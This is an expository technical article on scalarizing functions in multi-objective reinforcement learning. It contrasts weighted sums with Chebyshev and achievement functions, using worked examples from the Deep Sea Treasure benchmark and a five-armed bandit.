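# Chebyshev and achievement scalarizing functions in multi-objective reinforcement learning

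## Vector rewards, policies and Pareto fronts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number as its reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Multi-objective reinforcement learning is for tasks where one number is not enough, so the environment returns a vector of rewards, with one number per objective. For example, a delivery van should arrive quickly and burn little fuel, but the fastest route is seldom the one that burns the least.

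The agent must still choose one policy, and a scalarizing function lets it do so by turning the vector into a single score. The most common is the weighted sum, which multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results, but it misses good trade-offs in some problems. The Chebyshev function scores a result by its largest weighted shortfall from a point slightly better than anything the agent could achieve on each objective. Achievement scalarizing functions, a broader class, score results against the levels a user would like to reach. Both come from the optimisation theory of the 1970s and 1980s, and researchers first used the Chebyshev function in Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, in 2013. Much of the trouble since then arises because the algorithms rely on scores that add up over time, which the largest shortfall does not.

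Some researchers think a single reward number is always enough, a view Richard Sutton calls the reward hypothesis. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) argues against this, using the example of a public transport system that trades commuters' time against pollution. If the price of pollution credits changes every day, nobody knows the right weights while the agent is learning, so it makes more sense to learn a set of solutions and choose among them later. If a new train line would spoil a view, nobody may be able to price the loss. Even if a designer knows exactly how to score every outcome, the score may be nonlinear, and standard algorithms cannot optimise it directly. Chebyshev and achievement functions are nonlinear, so they have this problem.

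### The decision process

The usual model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, a probability distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The multi-objective version differs only in that $R$ returns a vector of $n$ numbers instead of a single number.

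The return is the total reward the agent collects from some moment $t$ onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$\mathbf{R}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, \mathbf{r}_{t+k+1}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward counts for about 35% as much if it arrives ten steps later. Tasks that always end within a limited number of steps do not need discounting, so $\gamma$ can be 1.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy fixes one action in each situation, while a randomized policy may choose its action by chance. Either kind can be stationary, meaning it depends only on the current state, or have memory. It can be useful to remember the accrued return, which is the reward vector already collected in the current episode (one run of the task from start to finish). With this memory, a van that has burned a lot of fuel in the morning could drive more gently in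 the afternoon.

In the standard discounted setting with one reward, there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, so it needs neither randomness nor memory. The best policy may need one or the other when there are several objectives and the score is nonlinear, so it is important to state which policies the user will accept. Roijers and colleagues point to clinical treatment as a case where randomizing could be undesirable or even unethical.

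The value vector of a policy $\pi$ is its expected return from the start, one number per objective:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, \mathbf{r}_{k+1} \;\middle|\; \pi\right]$$

For a stationary policy, the value of each state also obeys the Bellman equation, which ties it to the values of the states that can follow:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(s,a) \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\left[\mathbf{R}(s,a,s') + \gamma \mathbf{V}^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

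Here $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Most standard algorithms rely on this equation, which holds only because returns are sums. It works for vectors as well as single numbers because each objective's rewards add up separately.

### Dominance and the special points

Unlike single numbers, vectors often have no order. If one policy delivers faster and another uses less fuel, their value vectors alone do not determine which is better. Dominance still ranks some pairs of policies. One policy dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, and strictly dominates it when it is better on every objective. A policy is Pareto optimal when no other policy dominates it, and weakly Pareto optimal when no other policy strictly dominates it. Every Pareto optimal policy is therefore also weakly Pareto optimal, but a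 weakly Pareto optimal policy may not be Pareto optimal.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how with a bandit problem. A bandit has one state, and the episode ends after the agent chooses one of several "arms". The paper's bandit has five arms and two rewards.

| Arm | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Status among deterministic policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | strictly dominated |
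| a2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | weakly Pareto optimal only |
| a3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | strictly dominated |
| a4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Pareto optimal |
| a5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | strictly dominated |

Arm a4 beats a1, a3 and a5 on both rewards. It ties with a2 on reward 1 and beats it on reward 2, so a2 is not strictly dominated. Anyone who values reward 2 at all would prefer a4 to a2, but a score based only on reward 1 rates them equally. A method that guarantees only weak Pareto optimality might return either.

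The Pareto front is the set of value vectors of all Pareto optimal policies in a stated class. In the bandit, it is the single point (0.8, 0.7). Roijers and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues use the term for the policies themselves, while Felten, Alegre and colleagues, in *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use it for the value vectors. This difference matters little unless several policies share the same value vector. The choice of policy class matters more, because allowing randomized policies can change the front.

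The ideal point consists of the best attainable value of each objective taken separately, and usually no single policy reaches it. The utopia point lies slightly beyond the ideal point. Qiu and colleagues add a small positive number to each best value to obtain it, so every policy falls short of it on every objective. The nadir point consists of the worst value of each objective on the Pareto front.

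In the five-armed bandit, the front has only one point, so the ideal and the nadir coincide at (0.8, 0.7). Without a4, the front consists of a2 and a3, the ideal point is (0.8, 0.5), which no arm achieves, and the nadir is (0.3, 0.2). The nadir is easy to get wrong because it depends only on points on the front, so the worst rewards in the bandit, (0.1, 0.1), do not affect it.

### Scoring averages and averaging scores

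Many tasks involve chance, so the same policy can produce different returns in different episodes. A scalarizing function $f$ can then come in at two places. Under the scalarized expected return (SER), one averages the returns first and scores the average. Under the expected scalarized return (ESR), one scores each episode's return and averages the scores:

$$\text{SER} = f\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_{k+1} \;\middle|\; \pi\right]\right) \qquad \text{ESR} = \mathbb{E}\left[f\left(\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_{k+1}\right) \;\middle|\; \pi\right]$$

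Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) give everyday examples of SER and ESR in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. A logistics company makes many deliveries and cares about its average delivery time and average fuel use, so SER fits. A patient weighing a treatment's effectiveness against its side effects cares about her own outcome rather than the average over all patients, so ESR fits.

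SER and ESR can rank the same two treatments in opposite orders. Suppose doctors rate each outcome from 0 to 10 on relief and on freedom from side effects, and take the lower rating as the score. Treatment A gives half the patients (10, 0) and the other half (0, 10), while treatment B gives everyone (4, 4). Under SER, A scores 5 because its average outcome is (5, 5), and B scores 4. Under ESR, B still scores 4, but A scores 0 because every patient has a zero on one of the two ratings.

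A weighted sum gives the same result whether it is applied to each episode's return before averaging or to the average return, because expectation is linear. The two criteria also agree when the environment and the policy are both deterministic, because every episode then gives the same return. Outside those cases, anyone using a Chebyshev or achievement function has to decide which criterion to optimise.

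### Q-learning

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is the best-known value-based method, a method that estimates the value of each action and picks the best-looking one. In the basic version, with a single reward, the agent keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. The entry is its current estimate of the return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the agent corrects one entry:

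$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The error in brackets is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best-looking next action, minus the old estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the agent corrects in each update. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$, an old estimate of 10, a reward of −1 and a best next estimate of 20 give an error of 9, and the entry moves to 10.9. The agent must also sometimes try actions that look worse, or it would never find out that an early estimate was wrong.

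The maximum in this rule is a problem when rewards are vectors, because a set of vectors may have no largest member. The general multi-objective algorithm that Vamplew and colleagues describe stores a vector in each entry and uses a scalarizing function to decide which action looks best. It then applies the correction to each objective separately.

### Deep Sea Treasure

Much of the research on these functions uses one small test problem, Deep Sea Treasure, which Peter Vamplew and colleagues proposed in work first published online in 2010. A submarine starts in the top-left corner of a grid and moves up, down, left or right. Ten treasures lie on the sea floor, and the richer ones are further away. Every step gives a reward of −1 on the time objective. The reward on the treasure objective is 0 until the submarine reaches a treasure, which gives a reward equal to its value and ends the episode.

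The problem is tiny. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem*, count 110 cells in the original 10 × 11 grid, of which the submarine can enter 60, so a Q-table needs about 240 entries. Moves are fully deterministic, and an episode stops after 1,000 steps if the submarine has found nothing. Cassimon and colleagues also prove that bumping into a wall or running out of time always leads to a dominated result. What remains is a choice among ten treasures, each by a shortest route. These are the undiscounted results, with the height of a straight line drawn between the two end points for comparison:

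| Time | Treasure | Height of the line at that time |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 |
| −3 | 2 | 14.7 |
| −5 | 3 | 28.3 |
| −7 | 5 | 42.0 |
| −8 | 8 | 48.8 |
| −9 | 16 | 55.7 |
| −13 | 24 | 83.0 |
| −14 | 50 | 89.8 |
| −17 | 74 | 110.3 |
| −19 | 124 | 124 |

All ten are Pareto optimal because each larger treasure takes longer to reach. The ideal point is (−1, 124), the largest treasure after a single step, and the nadir is (−19, 1).

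Discounting can change which treasures are on the Pareto front. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the treasure of 24 is worth about 6.8 from the start of the episode, while the treasure of 16, which the agent reaches four steps sooner, is worth about 6.9. The treasure of 24 is then worse on both objectives, so it is no longer on the front.

Treasure values also differ between publications, as Cassimon and colleagues warn. A 2014 variant is called Bountiful Sea Treasure, and one group changed the values in 2016 to make the front convex. In MO-Gymnasium, a widely used software library of test problems, the default is a convex map from 2019 whose richest treasure is worth only 23.7, according to Farama Foundation's *Deep-Sea-Treasure* page. The original values are in a separate version, which Farama Foundation's *Available environments* page lists as "deep-sea-treasure-concave-v0". Two papers can therefore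 both report results on Deep Sea Treasure for quite different problems. Success on the default map is no evidence that a method can find the non-convex points of the original.

A front is convex when the region below it is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points of the region stays inside it. A front made of separate points, like this one, is non-convex if any point lies below a straight line joining two others (or below a plane, with three objectives). Such points make up the non-convex part of the front. In the original Deep Sea Treasure, eight of the ten points lie below the line joining the two end points. After 14 steps, for instance, the line is at 89.8 and the treasure is worth 50.

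Many authors call such a front "concave", as Felten and colleagues do for the original map. In calculus, though, a concave curve bulges upward, which is the shape of the fronts these authors call convex. Papers that minimise costs add to the confusion because their attainable results lie above the front, so the curves are flipped vertically. The term "non-convex" avoids most of this. "Convex hull" also has a special meaning in this field. In geometry it is the smallest convex region containing a set of points, but Roijers and colleagues use it for only the policies that are optimal under some weighted sum.

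## What weighted sums can and cannot select (1955 to 2010)

Researchers were studying weighted sums in the 1950s as part of linear programming, which finds the best value of a linear function under linear constraints. In *Parametric Objective Function (Part 1)*, Saaty and Gass (1954) considered minimising a cost made up of one linear function plus an adjustable number, $\lambda$, times another. They described how to find every solution that is best for some value of $\lambda$. *The computational algorithm for the parametric objective function* (Gass and Saaty, 1955) presented the method as a way to handle two objectives, laying out all solutions according to the relative weight. *Parametric Objective Function (Part 2)* (Gass and Saaty, 1955) outlined an extension to more parameters.

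The method uses the simplex algorithm, which searches the corners of the region that the constraints allow. Once it has found the best corner for one value of $\lambda$, it can calculate how far $\lambda$ can move before a neighbouring corner becomes just as good. That neighbour is then best for the next interval. Apart from some special cases, each solution has exactly one interval, and neighbouring intervals share only an end point.

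For example, suppose we want to maximise both $x$ and $y$, subject to $x + 3y \le 12$, $3x + y \le 12$ and $x, y \ge 0$. The Pareto front runs from the corner (0, 4) through (3, 3) to (4, 0). With a weight of $w$ on $x$ and $1-w$ on $y$, the three corners score $4(1-w)$, 3 and $4w$. So (0, 4) is best when $w$ is below 1/4, (3, 3) is best between 1/4 and 3/4, and (4, 0) is best above 3/4. Every corner on the front is best for some range of weights.

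Weighted sums are also very convenient in reinforcement learning, because a weighted sum of rewards is itself a reward. Weighting the rewards at each step gives the same total as weighting the return at the end:

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_{k+1} = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \left(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{k+1}\right)$$

In Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine problem from the previous section, suppose treasure has a weight of 0.1 and time a weight of 0.9. Each step then subtracts 0.9 from the score, and the richest treasure adds 12.4. The 19-step trip to that treasure scores 12.4 − 17.1 = −4.7, the same as weighting the final result (−19, 124). The designer can therefore compute one number per step and pass it to Q-learning or any other single-objective method without changing anything else. The usual guarantees for a single reward still hold.

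### Supporting lines and planes

In *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, Geoffrion (1967) examined what is lost by combining several criteria into a weighted sum. He wrote the memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. He noted that most Air Force optimisation problems had several criteria and that analysts often reduced them to one. His first theorem implies that any result that maximises a weighted sum with positive weights is Pareto optimal.

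The proof is short. Suppose a policy with value vector $\mathbf{V}$ has the highest weighted sum, but another policy, with value vector $\mathbf{U}$, dominates it. The difference between their scores is

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{U} - \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V} = \sum_i w_i \, (U_i - V_i)$$

All the weights are positive and $\mathbf{U}$ is at least as good on every objective, so no term in the sum is negative. $\mathbf{U}$ is also better on at least one objective, so at least one term is positive. The second policy therefore has the higher score, which contradicts the assumption.

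The proof fails if a weight is zero. With no weight on time, a submarine that wanders for 30 steps before reaching the richest treasure gets the same score as one that goes straight there in 19. The wandering policy is weakly Pareto optimal, since no policy collects more treasure, but the direct route dominates it.

A weighted sum can also be understood geometrically. With two objectives, all points with the same score lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. Maximising the score means sliding the line outward, keeping its slope fixed, to the last position where it still touches the achievable set. The points it touches there have the highest score. The whole set then lies on the line or on one side of it, and the line is called a supporting line. With three objectives it is a supporting plane. A weighted sum can select a point only if a supporting line or plane passes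 through it.

If the region below the front is convex, every point on the front maximizes some weighted sum. The results that would be better than a given point on both objectives form a quadrant above and to the right of it, and the achievable region does not enter that quadrant. Both regions are convex, and a straight line can always separate two convex regions that do not overlap. This line has to pass through the chosen point, and its slope gives the weights, none of which is negative. If the front has a dent, the achievable region is not convex, and every line through a point in the dent cuts through the region, so no weighted sum selects that point.

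Even on a convex front, positive weights can miss a Pareto-optimal point. For example, the point (0, 1) is Pareto optimal on the front $y = 1 - x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. The curve is flat there, so the supporting line is horizontal and the weight on $x$ has to be zero. Any positive weight on $x$ selects a point with $x > 0$ instead.

Geoffrion argued that (0, 1) would be a strange choice anyway. Moving from $x = 0$ to $x = 0.01$ gains 0.01 on the first objective and loses only 0.0001 on the second, a ratio of 100 to 1, and smaller moves have even higher ratios. He called a Pareto optimal point "properly efficient" if these ratios have an upper limit $M$, meaning that any gain on one objective comes with a loss on some other objective of at least $1/M$ times the gain.

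His second theorem assumes that the set of options is convex and that each objective is a concave function of the option chosen. A result is then properly efficient exactly when it maximises some weighted sum with positive weights. With two objectives, the limit $M$ can be the larger weight divided by the smaller. If the weights are 3 and 1, switching from the selected result to any other gains at most three units on one objective for each unit lost on the other.

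Missing the improper points matters little compared with the convexity assumption, because under mild conditions the proper points come arbitrarily close to the improper ones. A finite set such as the ten treasures has no improper points, because there are only finitely many ratios to compare.

### Even weights, uneven points

A user who does not know the right weights in advance might try many of them and compare the resulting trade-offs. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) examined two complaints about this technique, which was by then standard in engineering. The first was that it finds points from all parts of the front only when the front is convex, which Das and Dennis explained geometrically. The second was that evenly spaced weights often produce badly spaced points even on convex fronts.

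The curve $y = 1 - x^2$ shows how this happens. With weight $w$ on $x$, the score is $wx + (1-w)(1-x^2)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $x = w / (2(1-w))$, which holds up to $w = 2/3$, where $x$ reaches its limit of 1. The left half of the table starts from evenly spaced weights, and the right half starts from evenly spaced values of $x$.

| Weight on $x$ | Selected $x$ | Desired $x$ | Weight needed |
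|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.286 |
| 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.4 | 0.444 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.545 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.615 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 or more |

Going from a weight of 0.4 to 0.6 skips more than 40% of the range of $x$, while going from 0.8 to 1 does not move the selected point. This happens because each weight selects the point where the curve has a particular slope. Where the slope changes slowly, a small change in the weight moves the selected point a long way. Das and Dennis calculated in the same direction as the right half of the table. They assumed various shapes for the front and worked out which weights would spread the points evenly. The required weights were often very uneven. In practice, the user does not know the shape of the front beforehand, so cannot use this calculation to choose weights.

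A straight stretch is the extreme case, because its slope is constant. In the linear programming example, every point on the segment between (0, 4) and (3, 3) ties for best at $w = 1/4$, and the points strictly between those two are not optimal at any other weight. Qiu and colleagues raise this as an objection to weighted sums in reinforcement learning. A learning algorithm normally returns one best policy, and finding all the policies that tie for best is computationally hard. The user can therefore set the right weight and still have no control over which of the tied trade-offs the algorithm returns.

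### Two treasures out of ten

On a non-convex front, such as the one in Deep Sea Treasure, a finer set of weights does not help. If the weight on treasure is $w$ and the weight on time is $1-w$, the nearest treasure, (−1, 1), and the farthest, (−19, 124), score

$$\text{nearest: } w - (1-w) = 2w - 1 \qquad \text{farthest: } 124w - 19(1-w) = 143w - 19$$

These are equal when $141w = 18$, so $w = 18/141$, or about 0.128. The nearest treasure scores highest below that weight, and the farthest scores highest above it. The table gives the undiscounted scores of all ten treasures just below, at and just above this threshold.

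| Time | Treasure | Score at $w = 0.10$ | Score at $w = 18/141$ | Score at $w = 0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | **−0.80** | **−0.74** | −0.70 |
| −3 | 2 | −2.50 | −2.36 | −2.25 |
| −5 | 3 | −4.20 | −3.98 | −3.80 |
| −7 | 5 | −5.80 | −5.47 | −5.20 |
| −8 | 8 | −6.40 | −5.96 | −5.60 |
| −9 | 16 | −6.50 | −5.81 | −5.25 |
| −13 | 24 | −9.30 | −8.28 | −7.45 |
| −14 | 50 | −7.60 | −5.83 | −4.40 |
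| −17 | 74 | −7.90 | −5.38 | −3.35 |
| −19 | 124 | −4.70 | **−0.74** | **2.45** |

The other eight treasures lose at every weight, and none comes close to winning even at the threshold. The treasure of 50, for example, lies below the line joining the nearest and farthest treasures. The score of any point on that line is a weighted average of the two end scores, so it cannot exceed the higher of them. Whenever $w$ is positive, the treasure of 50 scores less than the point directly above it on the line, so it loses to at least one of the ends. When $w$ is zero, only time counts and the nearest treasure wins.

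A user who tried the eleven weights 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 would get the nearest treasure twice and the farthest nine times. With equal weights, the farthest treasure scores 52.5 and the nearest scores 0. Rescaling the objectives does not help. If both run from 0 to 1 across the front, the threshold moves to 0.5, but the same eight treasures stay below the line.

How much this matters depends on what the user wants. At the threshold, one unit of treasure is worth 18/123 of a step, or about 0.146 steps. A user who would trade steps for treasure at a fixed rate should always take one of the two extremes, so the weighted sum misses nothing that this user needs. But if the submarine has air for only 15 steps, the user's preference is reasonable but not linear, and the best choice is the treasure of 50, which no weight will select.

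### The limitation reaches reinforcement learning

*Compensation and Weights for Trade-offs in Engineering Design* (2005) describes it as long known that a weighted sum may not find every point on a non-convex front. Weighting was also common in reinforcement learning, where Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues argued in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (2008) that the technique had "fundamental limitations" as a way to find Pareto optimal policies. They wanted systems to produce a set of policies that approximates the whole front. Their title refers to scalarisation in general, but the supporting-line argument rules out only weighted sums, because a function whose equal-score lines are bent can reach points in a dent in the front.

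Vamplew and Yearwood's group supported the argument with three new test problems whose Pareto fronts were known. A known front lets researchers count the points a method misses, which they cannot do from its results alone. In Deep Sea Treasure, for example, someone who saw only the results of the eleven weights would have two good policies and no reason to suspect that eight more existed.

Qiu and colleagues prove that weighted sums can miss Pareto optimal policies when the agent is limited to deterministic policies, although positive weights can reach all of them once the agent may randomize.

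## The Chebyshev function and its augmented form (1973 to 1983)

Compromise programming chooses a trade-off by picking the achievable result closest to an ideal that nobody can reach. Po-Lung Yu and Milan Zeleny published the idea in separate works in 1973. The answer depends on how we measure distance, and Miettinen (1994), in *On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications*, describes the usual family, the $L_p$ distances. If $\mathbf{z}$ is the ideal or utopia point, the shortfall of a value vector $\mathbf{V}$ on objective $i$ is $z_i - V_i$, and the distances are

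$$L_p = \left(\sum_i (z_i - V_i)^p\right)^{1/p} \quad (1 \le p < \infty) \qquad L_\infty = \max_i \,(z_i - V_i)$$

With $p = 1$, the distance is the sum of the shortfalls, so minimising it is the same as maximising a weighted sum with equal weights. With $p = 2$, it is the straight-line distance. Larger values of $p$ give more influence to the larger shortfalls, and at $p = \infty$ only the largest one counts. This last distance is named after Pafnuty Chebyshev, a nineteenth-century Russian mathematician.

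Deep Sea Treasure shows the difference. Its ideal point is (−1, 124), so we can take (0, 125) as the utopia point. Treasure values cover a much wider range than times, so in the table we divide each shortfall by its objective's range on the front, which is 18 steps for time and 123 for treasure.

| Result | Time shortfall | Treasure shortfall | $p = 1$ | $p = 2$ | $p = \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
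| (−1, 1) | 0.056 | 1.008 | **1.064** | 1.010 | 1.008 |
| (−14, 50) | 0.778 | 0.610 | 1.388 | **0.988** | **0.778** |
| (−19, 124) | 1.056 | 0.008 | **1.064** | 1.056 | 1.056 |

The two end points tie on the sum of shortfalls, as they do on a weighted sum at its threshold. Minimizing either of the other two distances selects the treasure of 50, which no weighted sum can select. But no value of $p$ selects any of the seven treasures missing from the table. Miettinen reports that Zeleny had found something similar in linear problems, where changing $p$ uncovers only a small part of the Pareto optimal set. Reaching the rest requires weights as well.

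Adding weights to the distance at $p = \infty$ gives the Chebyshev function, which the user minimises:

$$g(\mathbf{V}) = \max_i \, w_i \,(z_i - V_i)$$

With two objectives, all results with the same score lie on a right angle whose corner is at the lower left, with one arm running up and the other to the right. The corner is close to $\mathbf{z}$ for the best scores. As the score gets worse, it moves away from $\mathbf{z}$ along a straight path whose direction depends on the weights. The first achievable result that the right angle touches is the one chosen. The corner can reach into a dent by passing between the points on either side, which a straight line would hit first.

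The maximum has kinks where the worst objective changes from one to another, which causes problems for methods that rely on derivatives. Miettinen gives a standard solution, which is to add a variable $\alpha$ and minimise it subject to $\alpha \ge w_i (z_i - V_i)$ for every objective. Each constraint is smooth if the objectives are. A more recent alternative replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation.

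### Weights for every Pareto optimal point

In 1976, V. Joseph Bowman showed that the Chebyshev function can reach every Pareto optimal result, whatever the shape of the front. The proof gives the weights explicitly. Take a Pareto optimal value vector $\mathbf{v}$ and a utopia point $\mathbf{z}$ that is strictly better than every achievable result on every objective. Make each weight inversely proportional to the shortfall:

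$$w_i = \frac{c}{z_i - v_i}$$

The constant $c$ only makes the weights add up to 1. Every weighted shortfall of $\mathbf{v}$ then equals $c$, so $\mathbf{v}$ scores $c$. Now suppose some other result $\mathbf{u}$ scores $c$ or less. None of its weighted shortfalls can exceed $c$, so for every objective

$$\frac{c}{z_i - v_i}\,(z_i - u_i) \le c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad z_i - u_i \le z_i - v_i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u_i \ge v_i$$

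So $\mathbf{u}$ is at least as good as $\mathbf{v}$ on every objective. Since nothing dominates $\mathbf{v}$, the two vectors must be equal, and $\mathbf{v}$ is the only value vector with the best score.

The treasure of 8 lies deep in the dent. Its shortfalls from (0, 125) are 8 and 117, so the weights are proportional to 1/8 and 1/117, which gives 0.936 for time and 0.064 for treasure. All ten results score as follows:

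| Treasure | Time shortfall × 0.936 | Treasure shortfall × 0.064 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.936 | 7.936 | 7.936 |
| 2 | 2.808 | 7.872 | 7.872 |
| 3 | 4.680 | 7.808 | 7.808 |
| 5 | 6.552 | 7.680 | 7.680 |
| 8 | 7.488 | 7.488 | **7.488** |
| 16 | 8.424 | 6.976 | 8.424 |
| 24 | 12.168 | 6.464 | 12.168 |
| 50 | 13.104 | 4.800 | 13.104 |
| 74 | 15.912 | 3.264 | 15.912 |
| 124 | 17.784 | 0.064 | 17.784 |

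The nearer treasures lose because they are too small, and the farther ones lose because they take too long.

The proof doesn't rely on convexity, but it does need a utopia point. If $\mathbf{z}$ were the ideal point (−1, 124), the nearest treasure would have no shortfall on time, and calculating its weight would involve dividing by zero. Setting $\mathbf{z}$ also requires finding the best value of each objective before optimising the trade-off. *Multi-condition multi-objective optimization using deep reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kim and You, 2021) avoids this step in a method for problems such as designing aerofoils. It uses the negative Chebyshev score as the reward and keeps $\mathbf{z}$ slightly beyond the best values found so far. Moving $\mathbf{z}$ changes the scores, so the neural network takes the current $\mathbf{z}$ as an input. Each episode lasts a single step, so there are no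 rewards to add up over time.

Qiu and colleagues extend the coverage result to policies, including deterministic ones. They also use the Chebyshev function to distinguish trade-offs on a straight part of the front. In their example, one arm gives a reward of (0.2, 0.8), another gives (0.8, 0.2), and the agent may mix them at random. All mixtures tie under a weighted sum with equal weights, but the Chebyshev function can select each mixture with its own weights. For example, the mixture with expected reward (0.6, 0.4) has shortfalls of about 0.2 and 0.4 from a utopia point just above (0.8, 0.8), so weights of about 2/3 and 1/3 select it.

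### Narrow ranges of weights

Bowman's result guarantees only that suitable weights exist. We calculated them from the shortfalls of the treasure of 8, which an agent does not know until it has found that treasure. In practice, users try a range of weights and can easily miss a good outcome.

If $w$ is the weight on time and $1-w$ the weight on treasure, the treasure of 24 wins only when $w$ is between about 0.878 and 0.893. Its shortfalls are 13 in time and 101 in treasure. Below this range, the treasure shortfall determines its score, and the treasure of 50, with shortfalls of 14 and 75, does better. The two tie when $101(1-w) = 14w$, so $w = 101/115$. Above the range, the 13 steps determine its score, and the treasure of 16, with shortfalls of 9 and 109, does better. That tie comes when $13w = 109(1-w)$, so $w = 109/122$. The table gives the same calculation for all ten treasures, first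 in the original units and then with each shortfall divided by its range as before.

| Treasure | Winning time weights, original units | Winning time weights, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.976 to 1 | 0.858 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.961 to 0.976 | 0.783 to 0.858 |
| 3 | 0.946 to 0.961 | 0.718 to 0.783 |
| 5 | 0.938 to 0.946 | 0.687 to 0.718 |
| 8 | 0.929 to 0.938 | 0.655 to 0.687 |
| 16 | 0.893 to 0.929 | 0.551 to 0.655 |
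| 24 | 0.878 to 0.893 | 0.514 to 0.551 |
| 50 | 0.815 to 0.878 | 0.392 to 0.514 |
| 74 | 0.729 to 0.815 | 0.282 to 0.392 |
| 124 | 0 to 0.729 | 0 to 0.282 |

In the original units, the eleven weights 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 find four of the ten treasures (1, 16, 74 and 124), compared with two for a weighted sum. Weights in steps of 0.01 find all ten, but if each weight needs its own training run, that takes 101 runs to get ten policies.

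Rescaling helps because it spreads the ranges more evenly. The same eleven weights now find seven treasures and miss only those worth 3, 8 and 24. *A study of column generation embedded in scalarization methods* (2026) rescales this way for a problem of cutting stock material into pieces, dividing each objective by the difference between its values at the two ends of the front. Users of reinforcement learning may not know these values beforehand and would then have to estimate them.

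The table also shows why the weights are a poor measure of importance. Equal weights select the treasure of 124 in the original units but the treasure of 50 after rescaling, although the problem has not changed. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about engineering design, treating the weights as scaling the deviations from the ideal rather than as direct statements of an engineer's preferences.

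Helfrich, Perini and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of the weighted Tchebycheff weight set decomposition*, prove that in a finite problem every Pareto optimal result is the best choice throughout a small region around the weights from Bowman's proof, so a fine enough grid of weights will find them all. But with three or more objectives, the set of weights that select a result may not be convex. In one of their examples, a result with shortfalls (3, 1, 2) is a best choice, possibly tied, at weights (0.24, 0.72, 0.04) and at (0.24, 0.46, 0.30). Halfway between them, at (0.24, 0.59, 0.17), it scores 0.72, which is worse than the 0.59 scored by a result with shortfalls (2, 1, 3). If two sets of weights return the same result under a weighted sum, all the weights between them do too, so a search can skip those weights, but a search with the Chebyshev function cannot safely do this when there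 are three objectives.

In 1983, Ralph Steuer and Eng-Ung Choo published a procedure that helps a user find a preferred result rather than covering the front evenly. In the version Miettinen describes, the computer generates well-spread sets of weights, solves the problem for each, and shows the user a handful of clearly different results. The user picks a favourite, and the computer concentrates the next round of weights around those that produced it. After a few rounds, the user is choosing among similar results. Miettinen notes that the procedure takes a lot of computation, much of it for results that nobody uses, and that users who change their minds cannot recover the weights already ruled out. It still performed best of the four approaches that Buchanan and Daellenbach compared in 1987 on a problem with three objectives.

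### Ties and how to break them

The Chebyshev function ignores everything except the worst weighted shortfall, so it can give a dominated result the same score as the result that dominates it. Take two of the arms from the five-armed bandit, worth (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). With (1, 1) as the utopia point and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, they score

$$\max(0.9 \times 0.2,\; 0.1 \times 0.8) = 0.18 \qquad \max(0.9 \times 0.2,\; 0.1 \times 0.3) = 0.18$$

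The second arm gives 0.5 more of reward 2, but the arms tie when the weight on reward 1 is at least 0.8, because reward 1 then determines both scores. Below 0.8, the second arm has the better score.

Ties also occur in Deep Sea Treasure. With a time weight of 0.82 in the original units, the best choice is the treasure of 50. Its score is the weighted treasure shortfall, 0.18 × 75 = 13.5, because the weighted time shortfall is smaller, at 0.82 × 14 = 11.48. Two extra steps raise the time term to 0.82 × 16 = 13.12, which is still below 13.5, so the score does not change. Training an agent on this score therefore does not favor the shorter route.

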